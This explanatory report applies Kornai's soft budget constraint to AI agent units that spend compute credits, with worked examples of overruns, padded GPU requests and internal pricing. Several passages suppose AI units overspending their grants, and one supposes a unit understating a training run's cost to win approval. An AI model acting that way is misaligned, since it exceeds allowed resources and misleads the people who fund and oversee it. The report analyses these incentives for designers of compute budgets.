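# Soft budget constraints and investment hunger in AI units that request compute

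## What a soft budget constraint is

A soft budget constraint is a spending limit that the spender does not expect to be held to, because somebody else will probably pay for any overspending. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term in the 1970s to explain why state-owned firms in socialist economies kept asking for materials and investment however large their losses were. Economists have since found the same pattern in banks, hospitals, local governments and the divisions of large companies. A newer use of the term covers organisations that give AI agents a budget for computing power, or compute, and let the agents decide how to spend it.

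### A compute budget that runs out in week seven

Suppose a software company uses a group of AI agents as its testing department. The company grants the department 130,000 compute credits for a thirteen-week quarter, or 10,000 a week, and deducts two credits for each processor-hour. The agents choose how many tests to run and how much compute each gets. They use up the grant by the end of week seven. Work on the next release would stop without more credits, so the finance office adds them, and the agents continue at the same rate of about 18,600 a week. By the end of the quarter they have used about 241,000 credits, 86 per cent more than the grant.

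A *unit* is any part of an organisation that has a budget and asks for resources, whether people or AI run it. In an *AI unit*, one or more AI agents decide what to request and how to spend it. The company grants compute budgets in *compute credits*, its internal money, and the *internal price* is what it charges the unit for compute, here two credits per processor-hour. The *overrun* is the 111,000 credits the unit spent beyond its grant. The *funder* is whoever could cover the overrun, in this case the finance office, and a *rescue* is any act that covers it, such as a top-up, a loan that the unit never repays, or a waived charge. Under a *hard* budget constraint, nobody covers the overrun, so the agents would have had to cut back or stop in week seven.

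Something similar happened at Uber in 2026, although people did most of the spending there. Bratton (2026), in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, reported that AI coding tools had used up the company's AI budget for the year within a few months. According to Fortune (2026), Uber had urged its engineers to use the tools as much as possible and had ranked the engineers on leaderboards. Uber then set a limit of $1,500 a month per employee, with requests above it approved case by case, according to the research newsletter SemiAnalysis.

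Whether a budget constraint is soft depends on what the spenders expected beforehand, so an overrun like Uber's does not by itself show that the constraint was soft. Engineers competing for a place on a leaderboard may spend heavily without considering who will pay, and their overrun looks the same in the accounts as one by engineers who were counting on a top-up. Kornai tied the constraint to managers' expectations as early as 1979, and thirty years later he was still correcting people who overlooked that connection.

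### What Kornai saw in Hungary

On 1 January 1968 the Hungarian government dropped compulsory plan targets and made profit the main goal of its state firms, which in principle gave managers good reason to watch costs. Managers could now decide what to produce and whom to buy from, and they had a larger say in investment. Firms controlled a little under half of the 68 billion forints that Hungary invested in 1968, and 53 per cent of the 128 billion it invested in 1974. Ministries still fixed the prices of basic materials and kept some others within limits, but the remaining prices moved with the market.

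In practice, firms that lost money year after year stayed open. Kornai (2012) recalls in *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say* that their managers did not fear collapse because they could count on the authorities to bail them out. Losses did not threaten a firm's survival, so nobody had to take prices and costs seriously. Managers could also start investments carelessly, since the authorities would pay for any cost overruns. This led to what Kornai called investment hunger, a demand for investment resources that is never satisfied. The reform had given firms a reason to want profit but no penalty for failing to make one. Kornai at first attributed the authorities' leniency to paternalism. He later treated this explanation as one among many, and *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* disputes it.

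Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, dates the idea to 1976. He first published it three years later in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (Kornai 1979), the text of his presidential address to the Econometric Society. The address describes three limits that a firm may hit when it tries to produce more: the physical resources it can get, the demand for its product, and its budget. If the budget gives way and buyers are plentiful, only physical resources can stop the firm, and for the testing department those would be the processors.

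This was an unusual thing to say about a firm. Textbook economics gave budget constraints to households, while firms maximised profit subject to what their technology allowed. Vahabi (2001), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, traces what economists have meant by the term, and his distinctions are useful here. Take a buyer with money *R* who faces prices *P*<sub>x</sub> and *P*<sub>y</sub> and buys quantities *Q*<sub>x</sub> and *Q*<sub>y</sub>:

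*P*<sub>x</sub>*Q*<sub>x</sub> + *P*<sub>y</sub>*Q*<sub>y</sub> = *R*

As a record of past spending, the equation always holds, because every purchase was financed from somewhere. It holds even for the rescued firm and the testing department, whose accounts at the end of the quarter show 241,000 credits received and 241,000 spent. The American economist Robert Clower instead read it as the rule that no rational buyer plans a purchase without also planning how to finance it. Kornai agreed that the constraint concerns plans but denied that everyone obeys it. He treated it as an empirical question whether a manager planned within *R* or within *R* plus the rescue he was hoping for, and the answer varied between institutions. It could vary even within a single country. Vahabi points out that socialist households had hard constraints, since they could expect to cover their spending only from their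 own income.

### Softness is an expectation

Most later work starts from the definition in Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986). A budget constraint softens when the strict relation between a unit's spending and its earnings loosens because another institution will pay the excess. The more likely the unit thinks it is to get outside help, the softer the constraint.

Softness therefore comes in degrees. We can write it as *s*, which runs from 0 for a hard constraint to 1 for a fully soft one. A unit that plans to overrun by *x* expects to bear (1 − *s*)*x* itself. If *s* is 0.8, the testing department would expect to absorb about 22,000 of its 111,000 extra credits, for instance by cutting later work. An *s* of 0.8 can mean either a four-in-five chance that the finance office covers the whole overrun or a certainty that it covers four-fifths. The department absorbs the same amount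 on average in both cases, but in the first there is a one-in-five chance that the agents must stop with the tests half done.

According to Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector* (2009), a soft budget constraint exists in the mind of a decision-maker who expects a rescue, "either with good reason or wrongly", and acts on that expectation. Kornai called it an error to equate the constraint with a bailout, which is an event. People still confuse the two. Even the Econometric Society's *Janos Kornai A Memorial Sketch* (2022) explains the concept with an enterprise that keeps operating despite chronic losses because somebody bails it out.

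A department's budget constraint can be soft even when the department is wrong to expect a top-up. If the finance office firmly resolves to pay nothing next quarter but tells nobody, or nobody believes it, the department will spend as before, and the constraint will stay soft until the office refuses. Conversely, a department that has never heard of a top-up may live within its grant even though the finance office would have paid at once.

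According to Kornai, managers come to expect rescue mainly from experience, both their own and other people's. The more often rescues happen around a manager, the more that manager will count on one, so each rescue gives the next unit in trouble a better reason to hope. An organisation may also expect help because nobody else can do its work, or because its head is on good terms with those who hold the money. For example, if no release can ship without the testing department, that department can expect help from its first day, even if no unit has ever been rescued.

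Vahabi, following Szabó, distinguishes support that a unit secures before the financial period begins from a rescue that follows an overrun. Kornai's theory is mainly about the rescue. But a funder who dislikes rescues can avoid them by granting the department 241,000 credits at the outset. The department will then never overrun, though its budget restrains it no more than before.

### The unit, the funder and two exclusions

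In Kornai's early accounts the rescuer was typically a paternalistic state, although by 1980 he was already pointing to soft budgets under capitalism too. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) defines the term using two organisations, neither of which has to belong to a state. The BC-organization has a budget constraint, meaning that it must cover its spending from its revenue and whatever it started with. The supporting organisation, or S-organization, can cover all or part of a deficit. The constraint is soft when the BC-organization can expect that support and takes it into account. In this report, the BC-organization is the unit and the S-organization is the funder.

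This definition excludes two things that resemble a soft constraint. The first is an unexpected rescue. Suppose a fire in the data centre destroys a month of test results and the finance office pays for the reruns. The department gains credits, but the rescue cannot have distorted its earlier choices, because the department made them expecting to live within its grant. The rescue may well distort its next choices, so even one rescue can begin to soften a budget.

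Insurance is also not a soft budget constraint. If the department pays 500 credits a month into a reserve that covers reruns after hardware failures, its budget is not soft merely because it expects the reserve to pay, since it has bought that cover. If the premium matches the risk, the department bears the average cost of its own failures in advance, and the reserve owes it the money under terms both sides knew. The funder behind a soft constraint has collected no premium, owes nothing, and decides whether to pay only after the overrun has happened. Insurance can make people careless too (economists call this moral hazard), and insurers respond with deductibles and higher premiums. A reserve that charged far less than it paid out, year after year, would be insurance for the part the premium covered and a soft budget for the rest.

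Nothing in this definition is peculiar to socialism, and the pair turns up in many places.

| Unit | Funder | Typical rescue |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned firm | Ministry or other state body | Subsidy, tax exemption, easy credit |
| Bank | Central bank or government | Emergency loan, new capital |
| Hospital | The government or municipality that owns it | One-off transfer, special loan, higher payment per treatment |
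| Local government | Central government | Additional transfer |
| Division of a conglomerate | Headquarters | Money earned by other divisions |
| AI unit | Whoever controls the compute pool | Additional credits |

An AI unit most closely resembles a division of a conglomerate. Headquarters sets the division's budget, depends on its output and can cover its losses, and no outside creditor or bankruptcy court can force the division to close. A bank that rescues a borrower spends its own money, whereas a finance office can create compute credits by changing a number. Because this does not add processors, a rescue when all the processors are in use makes other units wait longer or get less compute, and the finance office may hardly notice that it has spent anything.

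### When the idea applies to an AI unit

These ideas apply to an AI unit only if it can choose how much compute to request. A program that runs the same batch of tests every night produces a bill, but it makes no decision that an expected rescue could change. If people set the amounts and the agents only carry out the work, the unit may still have a soft budget, but it is then an ordinary human-run unit whose managers expect the rescue.

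The unit must also be able to overrun its budget, and there is ample evidence that AI agents can. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overspent. In a typical case, an agent retries a failing step at a few cents a time, with no limit on the total, until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. Khan collected only overruns, so the catalogue doesn't show how common they are. A runaway loop also isn't evidence of a soft budget constraint, since the agent would have looped whether or not anyone paid the bill. Telling an agent its budget may not prevent an overrun either. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites evidence that language models often exceed a tight limit on their output when only the prompt states it. A cap, meaning a limit that software enforces, does stop the spending. But if somebody can raise the cap on request, the unit can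 still exceed its original grant, and what it expects of that person matters as much as what a Hungarian manager expected of the ministry.

The hardest condition to establish is that past rescues can influence what the unit does next. Human managers remember past rescues, but an AI agent may start each task with no memory of the last quarter. It may also be poor at predicting overruns, and an agent that cannot foresee an overrun cannot count on being rescued from it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether five frontier agents in four environments could predict how much more budget a task would need. It found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's general strength and its awareness of its budget.

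Past rescues can also influence agents through a log of earlier top-ups or instructions from people who remember them. Training can have the same effect without any memory. If the company keeps whichever version of its agents finishes the most tests, and has never dropped a version for overspending, the surviving versions will be those that ask for a great deal. No agent in such a unit needs to hold a belief about the finance office. Saying that the unit "expects" a rescue is then shorthand for saying that its requests depend on the history of rescues that its agents see or train under. An experimenter could check this by changing that history, keeping the work the same, and comparing the requests.

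## How expected rescue produces investment hunger and shortage

A unit that already has all the compute it wants will not ask for more just because the finance office would pay. Kornai therefore starts his explanation of why state firms asked for so much with the managers' wish to grow, and only then adds the soft budget.

### The expansion drive

Kornai called managers' wish to expand their units the expansion drive and described it at length in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). Managers believe in the work they are responsible for and can see what more they would do with another machine or building. Running a larger unit also brings them higher standing and often higher pay. Kornai thought the drive existed outside socialism too, for example among heads of private firms and hospital directors.

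The two systems differed in what restrained the desire to expand. A private owner who builds a plant and cannot sell its output loses money and may lose the firm. She fears this, so before building she asks whether there will be enough customers and what happens if costs rise, and in a bad year she may not want to invest at all. A state manager with the same ambitions had no such fear, and nothing inside the firm limited his applications for investment funds. The limit came from the ministry, which received more applications than it could finance and rejected many of them.

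Investment hunger is distinctive in that granting one request does not reduce the next. A state firm that got the plant it wanted soon applied for another, whereas a private firm may be satisfied for years.

Refusals also encouraged managers to understate costs when they applied. An honest estimate could lose out to a low one, and a ministry that had paid for half a factory seldom left it half built, so managers had reason to ask for little at first and reveal the full cost later. An AI unit could do the same by requesting 2,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for the first stage of a training run and revealing only later that the whole run needs 10,000. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents have anything like an expansion drive, though people can create one by rewarding a unit for how much it produces.

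### When only physical resources set the limit

The three limits in Kornai's 1979 address can be put in one line. Let *q*<sub>R</sub> be the output that a firm's physical inputs allow, *q*<sub>D</sub> the output its customers will take, and *q*<sub>B</sub> the output its budget will pay for. The most the firm can produce is the smallest of them:

*q* = min(*q*<sub>R</sub>, *q*<sub>D</sub>, *q*<sub>B</sub>)

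A soft budget removes the budget limit, *q*<sub>B</sub>, but not the demand limit, *q*<sub>D</sub>. A rescued steelworks that sold only to careful private builders would still have to stop when the builders had enough steel. But socialist steelworks sold mainly to other state firms, which also had soft budgets and would take nearly all the steel they could get. The buyers' soft budgets removed the sellers' demand limit, leaving only the resource limit, *q*<sub>R</sub>. Kornai called an economy resource-constrained if its firms usually stop at *q*<sub>R</sub>, and demand-constrained if they usually stop at *q*<sub>D</sub>. The argument depends on soft budgets being common. One unit with a soft budget among many with hard budgets will take more than its share of a compute pool, but it won't necessarily exhaust the pool.

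Looking back in 2012, Kornai illustrated the difference between capitalist and socialist economies with everyday examples. In a capitalist economy, the shelves are full, factories have spare capacity, phone companies compete for subscribers and workers outnumber jobs. Under socialism, people waited years for a phone line and employers were short of workers. In the 1979 address, Kornai traced shortages of consumer goods, housing, materials, investment goods and labour to the same main causes, a bold claim that drew most of the later criticism.

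A resource-constrained economy still has idle resources. Production needs all its inputs together, so when a factory runs out of bearings, its steel and workers sit idle. Kornai recalled that many Hungarian workplaces were short of labour while many others had "unemployment within the gates", with people on the payroll who had little to do. Compute can sit idle for the same reason. If a job needs eight GPUs in one machine and only seven are free, the job waits and the seven go unused. Firms that could not get what they needed often used a substitute, such as the wrong grade of steel, which Kornai called forced substitution. An AI unit does this when it runs a job on older chips or uses a smaller model than the task calls for.

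Kornai was working out this account of shortage by April 1978, in his inaugural lecture at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, *A hiány újratermelése* ("The Reproduction of Shortage"). He compared the process to pumping water from a tank. The water stands for slack, meaning stocks in warehouses, idle machines and people who could still take a job. In a demand-constrained economy, each firm stops pumping once it has what its sales require, so water remains in the tank. With soft budgets, no firm has a reason to stop, so the level falls until the pumps cannot reach what is left. The remaining water is slack in the wrong place or of the wrong kind, like the seven GPUs. Adding water raises the level only until the pumps draw it down again.

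Households drew on the same supply of goods as state firms, but their budgets were hard. When a state firm and a family both wanted building materials, the firm could pay whatever was necessary and the family could not. Soft budgets can therefore cause shortage for buyers who have never been rescued.

### How refusals make a shortage worse

Once supplies are unreliable, buyers protect themselves by ordering more than they need, ordering it before they need it, and keeping what they get. Each of these habits makes supplies less reliable for everyone else.

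Suppose four units share a pool of 100 GPUs and each needs 25. When requests exceed the pool, the scheduler, the software that allocates the GPUs, cuts every request by the same proportion. In week 1 each unit requests 25 and gets 25. In week 2 a fault disables 20 GPUs, so each unit gets only 20.

Technicians repair the fault before week 3, but the units have now been refused GPUs once. Each aims for 30 GPUs, the 25 it needs plus a reserve of 5. Each also assumes the scheduler will again fill only 80 per cent of a request, so it asks for 30 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5 GPUs. (The scheduler can share one GPU between units.) From then on, each unit scales its request to offset the previous week's cut.

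| Week | GPUs in the pool | Each unit asks for | Total requests | Share filled | Each unit gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 100% | 25 |
| 2 | 80 | 25 | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 37.5 | 150 | 67% | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 45 | 180 | 56% | 25 |
| 5 | 100 | 54 | 216 | 46% | 25 |

Requests grow by a fifth every week because each unit tries to get 30 GPUs but keeps getting 25. An administrator who looked only at the requests in week 5 would conclude that the company needs 216 GPUs, even though every unit has exactly what its work requires.

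Work starts to suffer when the units' needs differ. Suppose that in week 6 two units need 35 GPUs each and the other two need 15. The total is still 100, so honest requests would give every unit enough. But all four send the same inflated request again, and the scheduler gives each of them 25. Two units are now 10 GPUs short each, while the other two have 10 idle each. The units with idle GPUs keep them because they might not get them again next week. The units that fell short learn that a reserve of 5 was too small. They may also start requesting GPUs two weeks ahead, and any that arrive early will sit idle until the work is ready. The pool now has a real shortage, although it has as many GPUs as in week 1.

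A soft budget makes this padding cheap. If a unit with a hard budget asks for 54 GPUs and the scheduler has them, the unit must pay for 29 it does not need. A unit with a soft budget can pass most of that bill to the funder. But a hard budget only partly prevents padding. As long as every unit expects the scheduler to halve requests, even a careful one will ask for double. Private manufacturers also over-order scarce components, then cancel when supplies recover.

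The Slovenian economist Aleksander Bajt argued in *Irrelevance of the Soft Budget Constraint for the Shortage Phenomenon* (1991) that growth in demand which looks spontaneous is a response to uncertain deliveries. If so, some of what Kornai took for hunger was self-protection. Hunger and self-protection call for different remedies. If the units in the example are only protecting themselves, a pool of 120 GPUs would give each unit its 25 and its reserve of 5, and the requests would stop growing. Units with investment hunger would start new projects on the extra 20 GPUs and soon be short again.

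### More inputs, riskier projects and less saving

A unit that expects a rescue may change its behaviour in at least three ways: it may use more of its current inputs, start more and riskier projects, or put less effort into saving. Writers on soft budgets often treat these as one effect, though a unit can show one without the others.

The testing department's overrun came from heavier use of current inputs. Demand for these inputs is roughly limited by how much a unit can use. A factory can only put so much steel through its existing machines, and the testing agents will eventually run out of tests worth running. Hoarding can push demand above this limit.

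Investment has no such ceiling, since its purpose is to add machines, and soft budgets also affect which investments a unit prefers. Suppose the department can put 100 credits into one of two projects, and other departments will pay it for the results. The safe project returns 110 credits for certain, a gain of 10. The risky one returns 250 with a probability of 0.3 and nothing otherwise, an average loss of 25. If the funder covers a share *s* of any loss, the risky project is worth

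0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 100 × (1 − *s*) = 45 − 70(1 − *s*)

to the department. With a hard budget this is −25, and the department picks the safe project. Once *s* exceeds 0.5, the department does better with the risky one. At *s* = 0.8 it expects to gain 31 credits from a project that still costs the company 25 on average. The department keeps the winnings and shares the losses, so it prefers the gamble even though nobody in it has any special taste for risk.

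More risk is sometimes worthwhile. Vahabi points to a branch of contract theory in which soft budgets can be an efficient way to pay for innovation. A research unit that had to stop at the first overrun would avoid projects with unpredictable costs, including some that would be worth more than they cost.

Expecting rescue also gives a unit less reason to save compute, but this effect is harder to notice because it consists of things the unit does not do. Suppose the testing department could rewrite its tests to use 20 per cent less compute, but the rewrite would cause a delay that the department considers as bad as losing 20,000 credits. At its actual spending of 241,000 credits, the rewrite would save about 48,000, so the company should want it. But the whole saving would reduce the overrun, and if the department expects the funder to cover four-fifths of the overrun, it gains less than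 10,000 and leaves the tests as they are. With a hard budget of 130,000 credits, the same rewrite would free 26,000 for other tests, and the department would go ahead.

Kornai thought socialist economies were inefficient mainly because firms did little to cut costs and invested carelessly. He also noticed that the more a firm's survival depends on help from the state, the more time its managers spend on relations with politicians and the less on production. An AI unit with a soft budget might likewise gain more from writing a persuasive request for credits than from speeding up a test.

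Vahabi finds a contradiction in how Kornai measured this waste. Kornai treated soft budgets as observable in real firms, but compared them with an ideal market in which hard budgets go together with full efficiency. A real firm with a hard budget can still waste a good deal, for instance if it has no competitors and comfortable profits. The fair comparison for the testing department is a real department that has to stop when its credits run out, which may also run some bad tests.

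Weak efforts to save compute do harm even when a pool has plenty of spare GPUs. Shortage requires further conditions, and economists have disagreed for forty years about whether soft budgets cause it.

### Whether soft budgets cause the shortage

Stanislaw Gomulka raised the most damaging objection in *Kornai's Soft Budget Constraint and the Shortage Phenomenon* (1985), where he argued that prices held too low can explain shortage without soft budgets. Kornai's own description of socialism supports him. Households had hard budgets, yet they waited years for cars, flats and telephones because the state kept prices below the level at which supply would have met demand.

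Conversely, if prices are free to rise, firms with soft budgets will bid them up, and the result may be inflation without queues. Vladimir Popov and Jomo Kwame Sundaram argue in a short essay on soft budget constraints that controlled prices make shortage inevitable, while soft budgets alone need not produce it.

Kornai (1985) replied within the year in *Gomulka on the Soft Budget Constraint*. By 1986 he was claiming in print only that soft budgets weaken the response to prices, cause losses of efficiency and can produce excess demand "under certain conditions". Some of his followers still state the stronger version. Mihályi (2021), in *Professional and ethical dilemmas of economists*, associates softer budgets with an economy that is closer to the socialist type and has glaring shortages of all resources.

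The part of Kornai's case that still holds is that soft budgets weaken the response to prices. Suppose the four units each get 100 credits a week and a GPU costs 2 credits. Each unit can afford 50 GPUs, so if all of them can use that many, they will ask for 200 from a pool of 100. This is the shortage Gomulka described, and the low price is enough to cause it even though every budget is hard. If the price rises to 4 credits, units with hard budgets can afford only 25 GPUs each, and the shortage ends. But units that expect the finance office to cover the difference will still ask for 50, so the shortage can persist. If the company kept raising the price and the finance office kept paying, each credit would buy less and less, which is the inflation that Kornai's critics predicted.

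Kornai himself later gave an example in which the missing price causes much of the shortage. He described Hungary's health service as an island of the shortage economy inside capitalism, with waiting lists, forced substitution and informal payments to doctors. His general rule was that shortage must appear wherever the state owns most of the supply and provides it free. By the same reasoning, a company that gives its units free GPUs should expect a queue, even if it is strict about the rest of their budgets. The disagreement outlasted the planned economies. In *Kornai: Shortage versus surplus economies*, Nuti (2018) said that he had moved towards Kornai's views over fifty years of discussions and then set out where he still differed.

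The Hungarian economist Károly Attila Soós questioned whether excess total demand explains shortage. *Á Propos the Explanation of Shortage Phenomena* (Soós, 1984) considers both the volume of demand and what he called structural inelasticity, which occurs when producers do not shift from goods that pile up to goods that buyers are missing. Suppose the pool has 40 GPUs with large memories and 60 with small ones, while the units want 60 large and 40 small. Twenty requests for large GPUs go unfilled and twenty small GPUs stand idle, although total demand equals total supply and no unit has overrun its budget.

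Kornai also answered Soós in 1985. His theory had always allowed for idle resources that buyers could not use, so the example above does not contradict it. But the example does weaken the inference from a queue to a soft budget, since a mismatch produces the same queue. Soft budgets may still help the mismatch persist, because a supplier who will survive whatever he produces has little reason to change it. A team that runs a GPU pool may be in the same position.

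A measure of total demand and supply would show no shortage in that pool, which bears on a dispute over how short of goods the planned economies were. Portes defended models of the whole economy, which estimate whether total demand exceeded total supply. He thought they gave a more nuanced picture than the conventional one of perpetual shortage. People can still queue for particular goods when an economy is roughly in balance overall, so his objection weakens the claim that shortage was perpetual more than it weakens Kornai's account of what happened inside firms.

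Bajt thought the main cause of shortage was the state's preference for fast growth. Planners were better at generating demand for investment than at expanding production, and he expected shortage whatever kind of budgets firms had. In *The Socialist System* (1992), Kornai instead treated forced growth as a result. He described a causal chain of five blocks that starts with the undivided power of the Communist Party and its ideology. Soft budgets and paternalism are in the fourth block, and forced growth is in the fifth, alongside chronic shortage.

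Readers of the 1980 book could hardly have known about this chain. Kornai explained in 2012 that he had censored himself to get the book published legally in Hungary, writing "institutional attributes" where he meant the political system. Many Western economists misread him as saying that soft budgets were the ultimate cause of socialism's troubles. *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism* also treats soft budgets as a consequence. It traces the trouble to what decision-makers can know without a market, and treats the failure to enforce hard budgets as secondary.

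Bajt's objection is the easiest one for a company with a compute pool to overlook. Top management's preference for growth, such as Uber showed with its leaderboards, can exhaust a budget even if no engineer expects a rescue. The people who asked for the growth then also decide whether to pay for the overrun.

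## What an internal price does when overruns are covered

A company can raise the internal price of compute to get its units to use less. Demand falls less if the units expect to pay only part of the higher bill themselves. Kornai held that soft budget constraints weaken the response to prices, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### The price a unit perceives

Suppose a unit has a budget of *B* credits and buys *x* GPU-hours at *p* credits each. As long as its bill, *px*, is no more than *B*, the unit pays for everything. Beyond that point it expects the funder to cover a share *s* of the overrun and to deduct the rest from the unit's next grant. An overrunning unit therefore expects to pay

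*B* + (1 − *s*)(*px* − *B*)

One more hour adds *p* to the bill, but the unit pays only (1 − *s*)*p* of that, which is the price it perceives. The perceived price equals the full price under a hard budget and zero under a fully soft one.

A unit that wants to get the most out of its compute keeps buying until another hour is worth no more to it than the hour costs. Take a unit that already has *x* hours and values the next one at 100 − *x* credits. Its first hour is worth about 100 credits, its sixtieth about 40 and its hundredth nothing. The budget is 2,400 credits, and any credits left over keep their value because the unit can spend them next quarter. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real company.) If the unit overruns, it buys

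*x* = 100 − (1 − *s*)*p*

hours. A unit with a hard budget buys 100 − *p* hours. At a price of 40 that is 60 hours, which uses up the budget exactly. The table compares this price with one twice as high.

| Softness *s* | Hours bought at price 40 | Hours bought at price 80 | Funder pays at price 40 | Funder pays at price 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 60 | 400 | 1,200 |
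| 0.9 | 96 | 92 | 1,296 | 4,464 |

When the price doubles, the unit with the hard budget cuts its use by two-thirds, while the unit with a softness of 0.9 cuts its use only from 96 hours to 92. For the second unit, the higher price mainly moves credits from the finance office to the compute pool. The pool's income from that unit nearly doubles, from 3,840 to 7,360 credits, so a manager who looked only at the pool's accounts might conclude that the new price was working.

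Raising the price does not solve the problem if units differ in softness. At a price of 80, the unit with a softness of 0.5 buys 60 hours, as many as the unit with the hard budget bought at a price of 40. But the unit with the hard budget also pays 80 and now buys only 20 hours.

A small amount of softness may do no harm. At a price of 80, the unit with the hard budget spends 1,600 credits and saves 800. A unit that hopes for a rescue must first spend those 800 credits on hours worth less than 80 each, because the funder covers nothing until the budget is gone. The savings work like an insurance deductible. In this example, the unit does better to stay at 20 hours as long as *s* is below 0.25. Above that, it does better to overrun, and its demand jumps from 20 hours to more than 40. A company whose rescues slowly became more generous might see no change in demand for several quarters and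 then see demand double.

If rescue is uncertain, a cautious unit will overrun less than the formula predicts, because it might have to cover the whole overrun itself. The formula also assumes that the unit compares prices with values, and only experiments can show whether AI agents do.

### When unspent credits lapse

If the company cancels all unspent credits at the end of the quarter, a unit with a hard budget has no reason to save any. At a price of 80 credits an hour, it spends all 2,400 of its credits on 30 hours, even though it values each of the last ten hours at less than 80.

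The waste grows with the budget. Suppose the unit has 4,000 credits and compute costs 40 credits an hour. If the unit can save credits, it stops at 60 hours and keeps 1,600. If it cannot, it runs all 100 hours, and the last 40 use 1,600 credits' worth of compute to produce results worth 800. This happens even though the budget is hard and the unit never overruns.

Under this rule, only the size of the budget limits demand. The price still determines how many hours the budget buys, but doubling the price has the same effect as halving the budget, so the company could just as well hand out hours directly. The price itself restrains a unit within its budget only if the unit has a better use for a credit than buying the next hour.

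Lapsing credits also make overruns more attractive, because the unit no longer gives up savings to reach the point where rescue begins. At a price of 80 and a budget of 2,400, the unit starts to overrun once *s* passes 0.125, half the earlier threshold.

An AI unit may not value unspent credits even if it can carry them over. A human manager who expects to run the same department next year can spend then what she saves now. Agents that start each task without memory, or that the company trains to finish as many tests as possible this quarter, gain nothing from credits that arrive later, so they will treat unspent credits as worthless whatever the accounting rules are. To change that, the company would have to reward or select agents partly for their leftover credits, or instruct them to value what they save.

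### Economists' models of the rescued firm

In the example, the value of the compute is known before the unit buys it, whereas a Hungarian manager often had to order materials before he knew what the product would earn. He could therefore make a loss, and that possibility is central to most formal models of the soft budget constraint.

The literature begins with *Paternalism, buyers' and sellers' market* (Kornai and Weibull, 1983). Vahabi credits Kornai and Weibull with the first formal treatment of the Kornai effect, in which a firm that can count on bailouts demands more inputs than a firm under perfect competition. They wanted a more general description of the firm than profit maximisation, so they used Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, where a decision-maker settles for a result that is good enough, and treated profit maximisation as a special case. Satisficing fits a manager who mainly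 wants his firm to survive, but it fits less well with the ideal market that Kornai used as his standard for waste, where firms maximise profit.

*Budget constraints, bailouts, and the firm under central planning* (Goldfeld and Quandt, 1988) returns to a firm that maximises expected profit. In its models, the firm is uncertain about its output or the price it will get, and if it makes a loss it receives a subsidy whose size depends partly on the resources managers devote to lobbying. A soft budget can again raise demand for inputs, and so contribute to shortage. Goldfeld and Quandt acknowledged that Kornai's managers cared more about keeping their firms alive than about profit, so they reached his conclusion by assuming a motive he did not think managers had.

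A simplified version shows how cover for losses raises demand. Suppose the unit needs compute for a project with an even chance of failure. The results of a failed project are worth nothing. If the project succeeds, each hour is worth twice as much as in the earlier example, so the average value of another hour is still 100 − *x*. The unit must buy the hours in advance, and the funder covers a share *s* of any loss. The unit then pays the full price if it succeeds and (1 − *s*)*p* if it fails. Its average price is (1 − *s*/2)*p*, and it buys

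*x* = 100 − (1 − *s*/2)*p*

hours. At a price of 40, demand is 60 hours with a hard budget, 70 when *s* is 0.5 and 78 when *s* is 0.9.

Covering losses weakens the effect of the price less than covering overruns does. Even if the funder covers every loss in full, the unit still pays for its hours when the project succeeds. Its effective price is 20, so it buys 80 hours, or 60 if the price doubles. With full cover for overruns, it would buy 100 hours at either price. But this advantage is smallest for the risky projects that loss cover encourages, because the unit seldom pays the full price for them.

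The size of the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty a unit faces. Magee and Quandt (1994), in *The Kornai Effect with Partial Bailouts and Taxes*, studied firms that have uncertain costs and revenues, receive partial cover for losses and pay tax on profits. The Kornai effect was more prevalent when the subsidy rate was higher, the tax rate lower and the uncertainty greater. It was small when costs and revenues tended to rise together, presumably because such firms seldom make losses. The costs and revenues of an AI unit that answers customers' questions may rise together if it needs more compute only when there are more paying customers. Those of a research unit usually don't, since an experiment can cost far more than planned without becoming more valuable.

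Theorists disagree about how general the effect is. In a later paper, Goldfeld and Quandt found that when costs and revenues are both uncertain, the effect of bailouts on demand depends on the firm's technology and on how the two uncertainties are related. Their model can also have several equilibria. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (Pun, 1995) gives conditions under which softer budgets raise demand for inputs, including cases where the subsidy rate is random. *The 2 Kornai Effects* (Prell, 1996) uses a simpler model, in which softer budgets raise demand for inputs under any standard production function with diminishing returns.

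The weaker response to prices, which Prell calls the second Kornai effect, is less certain. It always holds when the value of additional input falls along a straight line, as in the example of 100 − *x*. With other production functions, it depends on how easily the firm can replace one input with another. If substitution is easy enough, a one per cent price rise cuts the soft-budget firm's demand by a larger percentage than the competitive firm's.

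The shape of the curve matters. Suppose instead that the next hour is worth 2,400/*x* credits, so its value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With a hard budget, doubling the price from 40 to 80 cuts demand from 60 hours to 30. With *s* at 0.5, it cuts demand from 120 hours to 60. Both units halve their use. The unit with the soft budget gives up more hours but still uses twice as much compute as the other at either price. If a unit's demand halves after a price rise, the company therefore cannot conclude from this that the unit's budget is hard.

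Vahabi points out that these models are also limited to firms that make a standard product. These firms may face uncertain costs and income, but they never have to discover what to make or how to make it. So the models fit the testing department better than a unit whose agents are looking for a new training method.

### Why a low price can do less harm than a free one

Raising the price until the queue disappears also affects the units that pay for their own compute. Suppose two units share a pool of 100 GPU-hours, and each values its next hour at 100 − *x*, where *x* is the number of hours it already has. If both have hard budgets, a price of 50 makes total demand equal the pool, and each unit gets 50 hours. This is the best division because the last hour is worth the same to both.

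Now suppose one unit has a softness of 0.9 while the other's budget stays hard. The soft-budget unit perceives only a tenth of the price, so the price must rise to about 91 for the two requests to total 100 hours. The soft-budget unit then gets about 91 hours and the other unit 9. The total value of the work is 22 per cent lower than under an equal split, although there is no queue and no GPU is idle.

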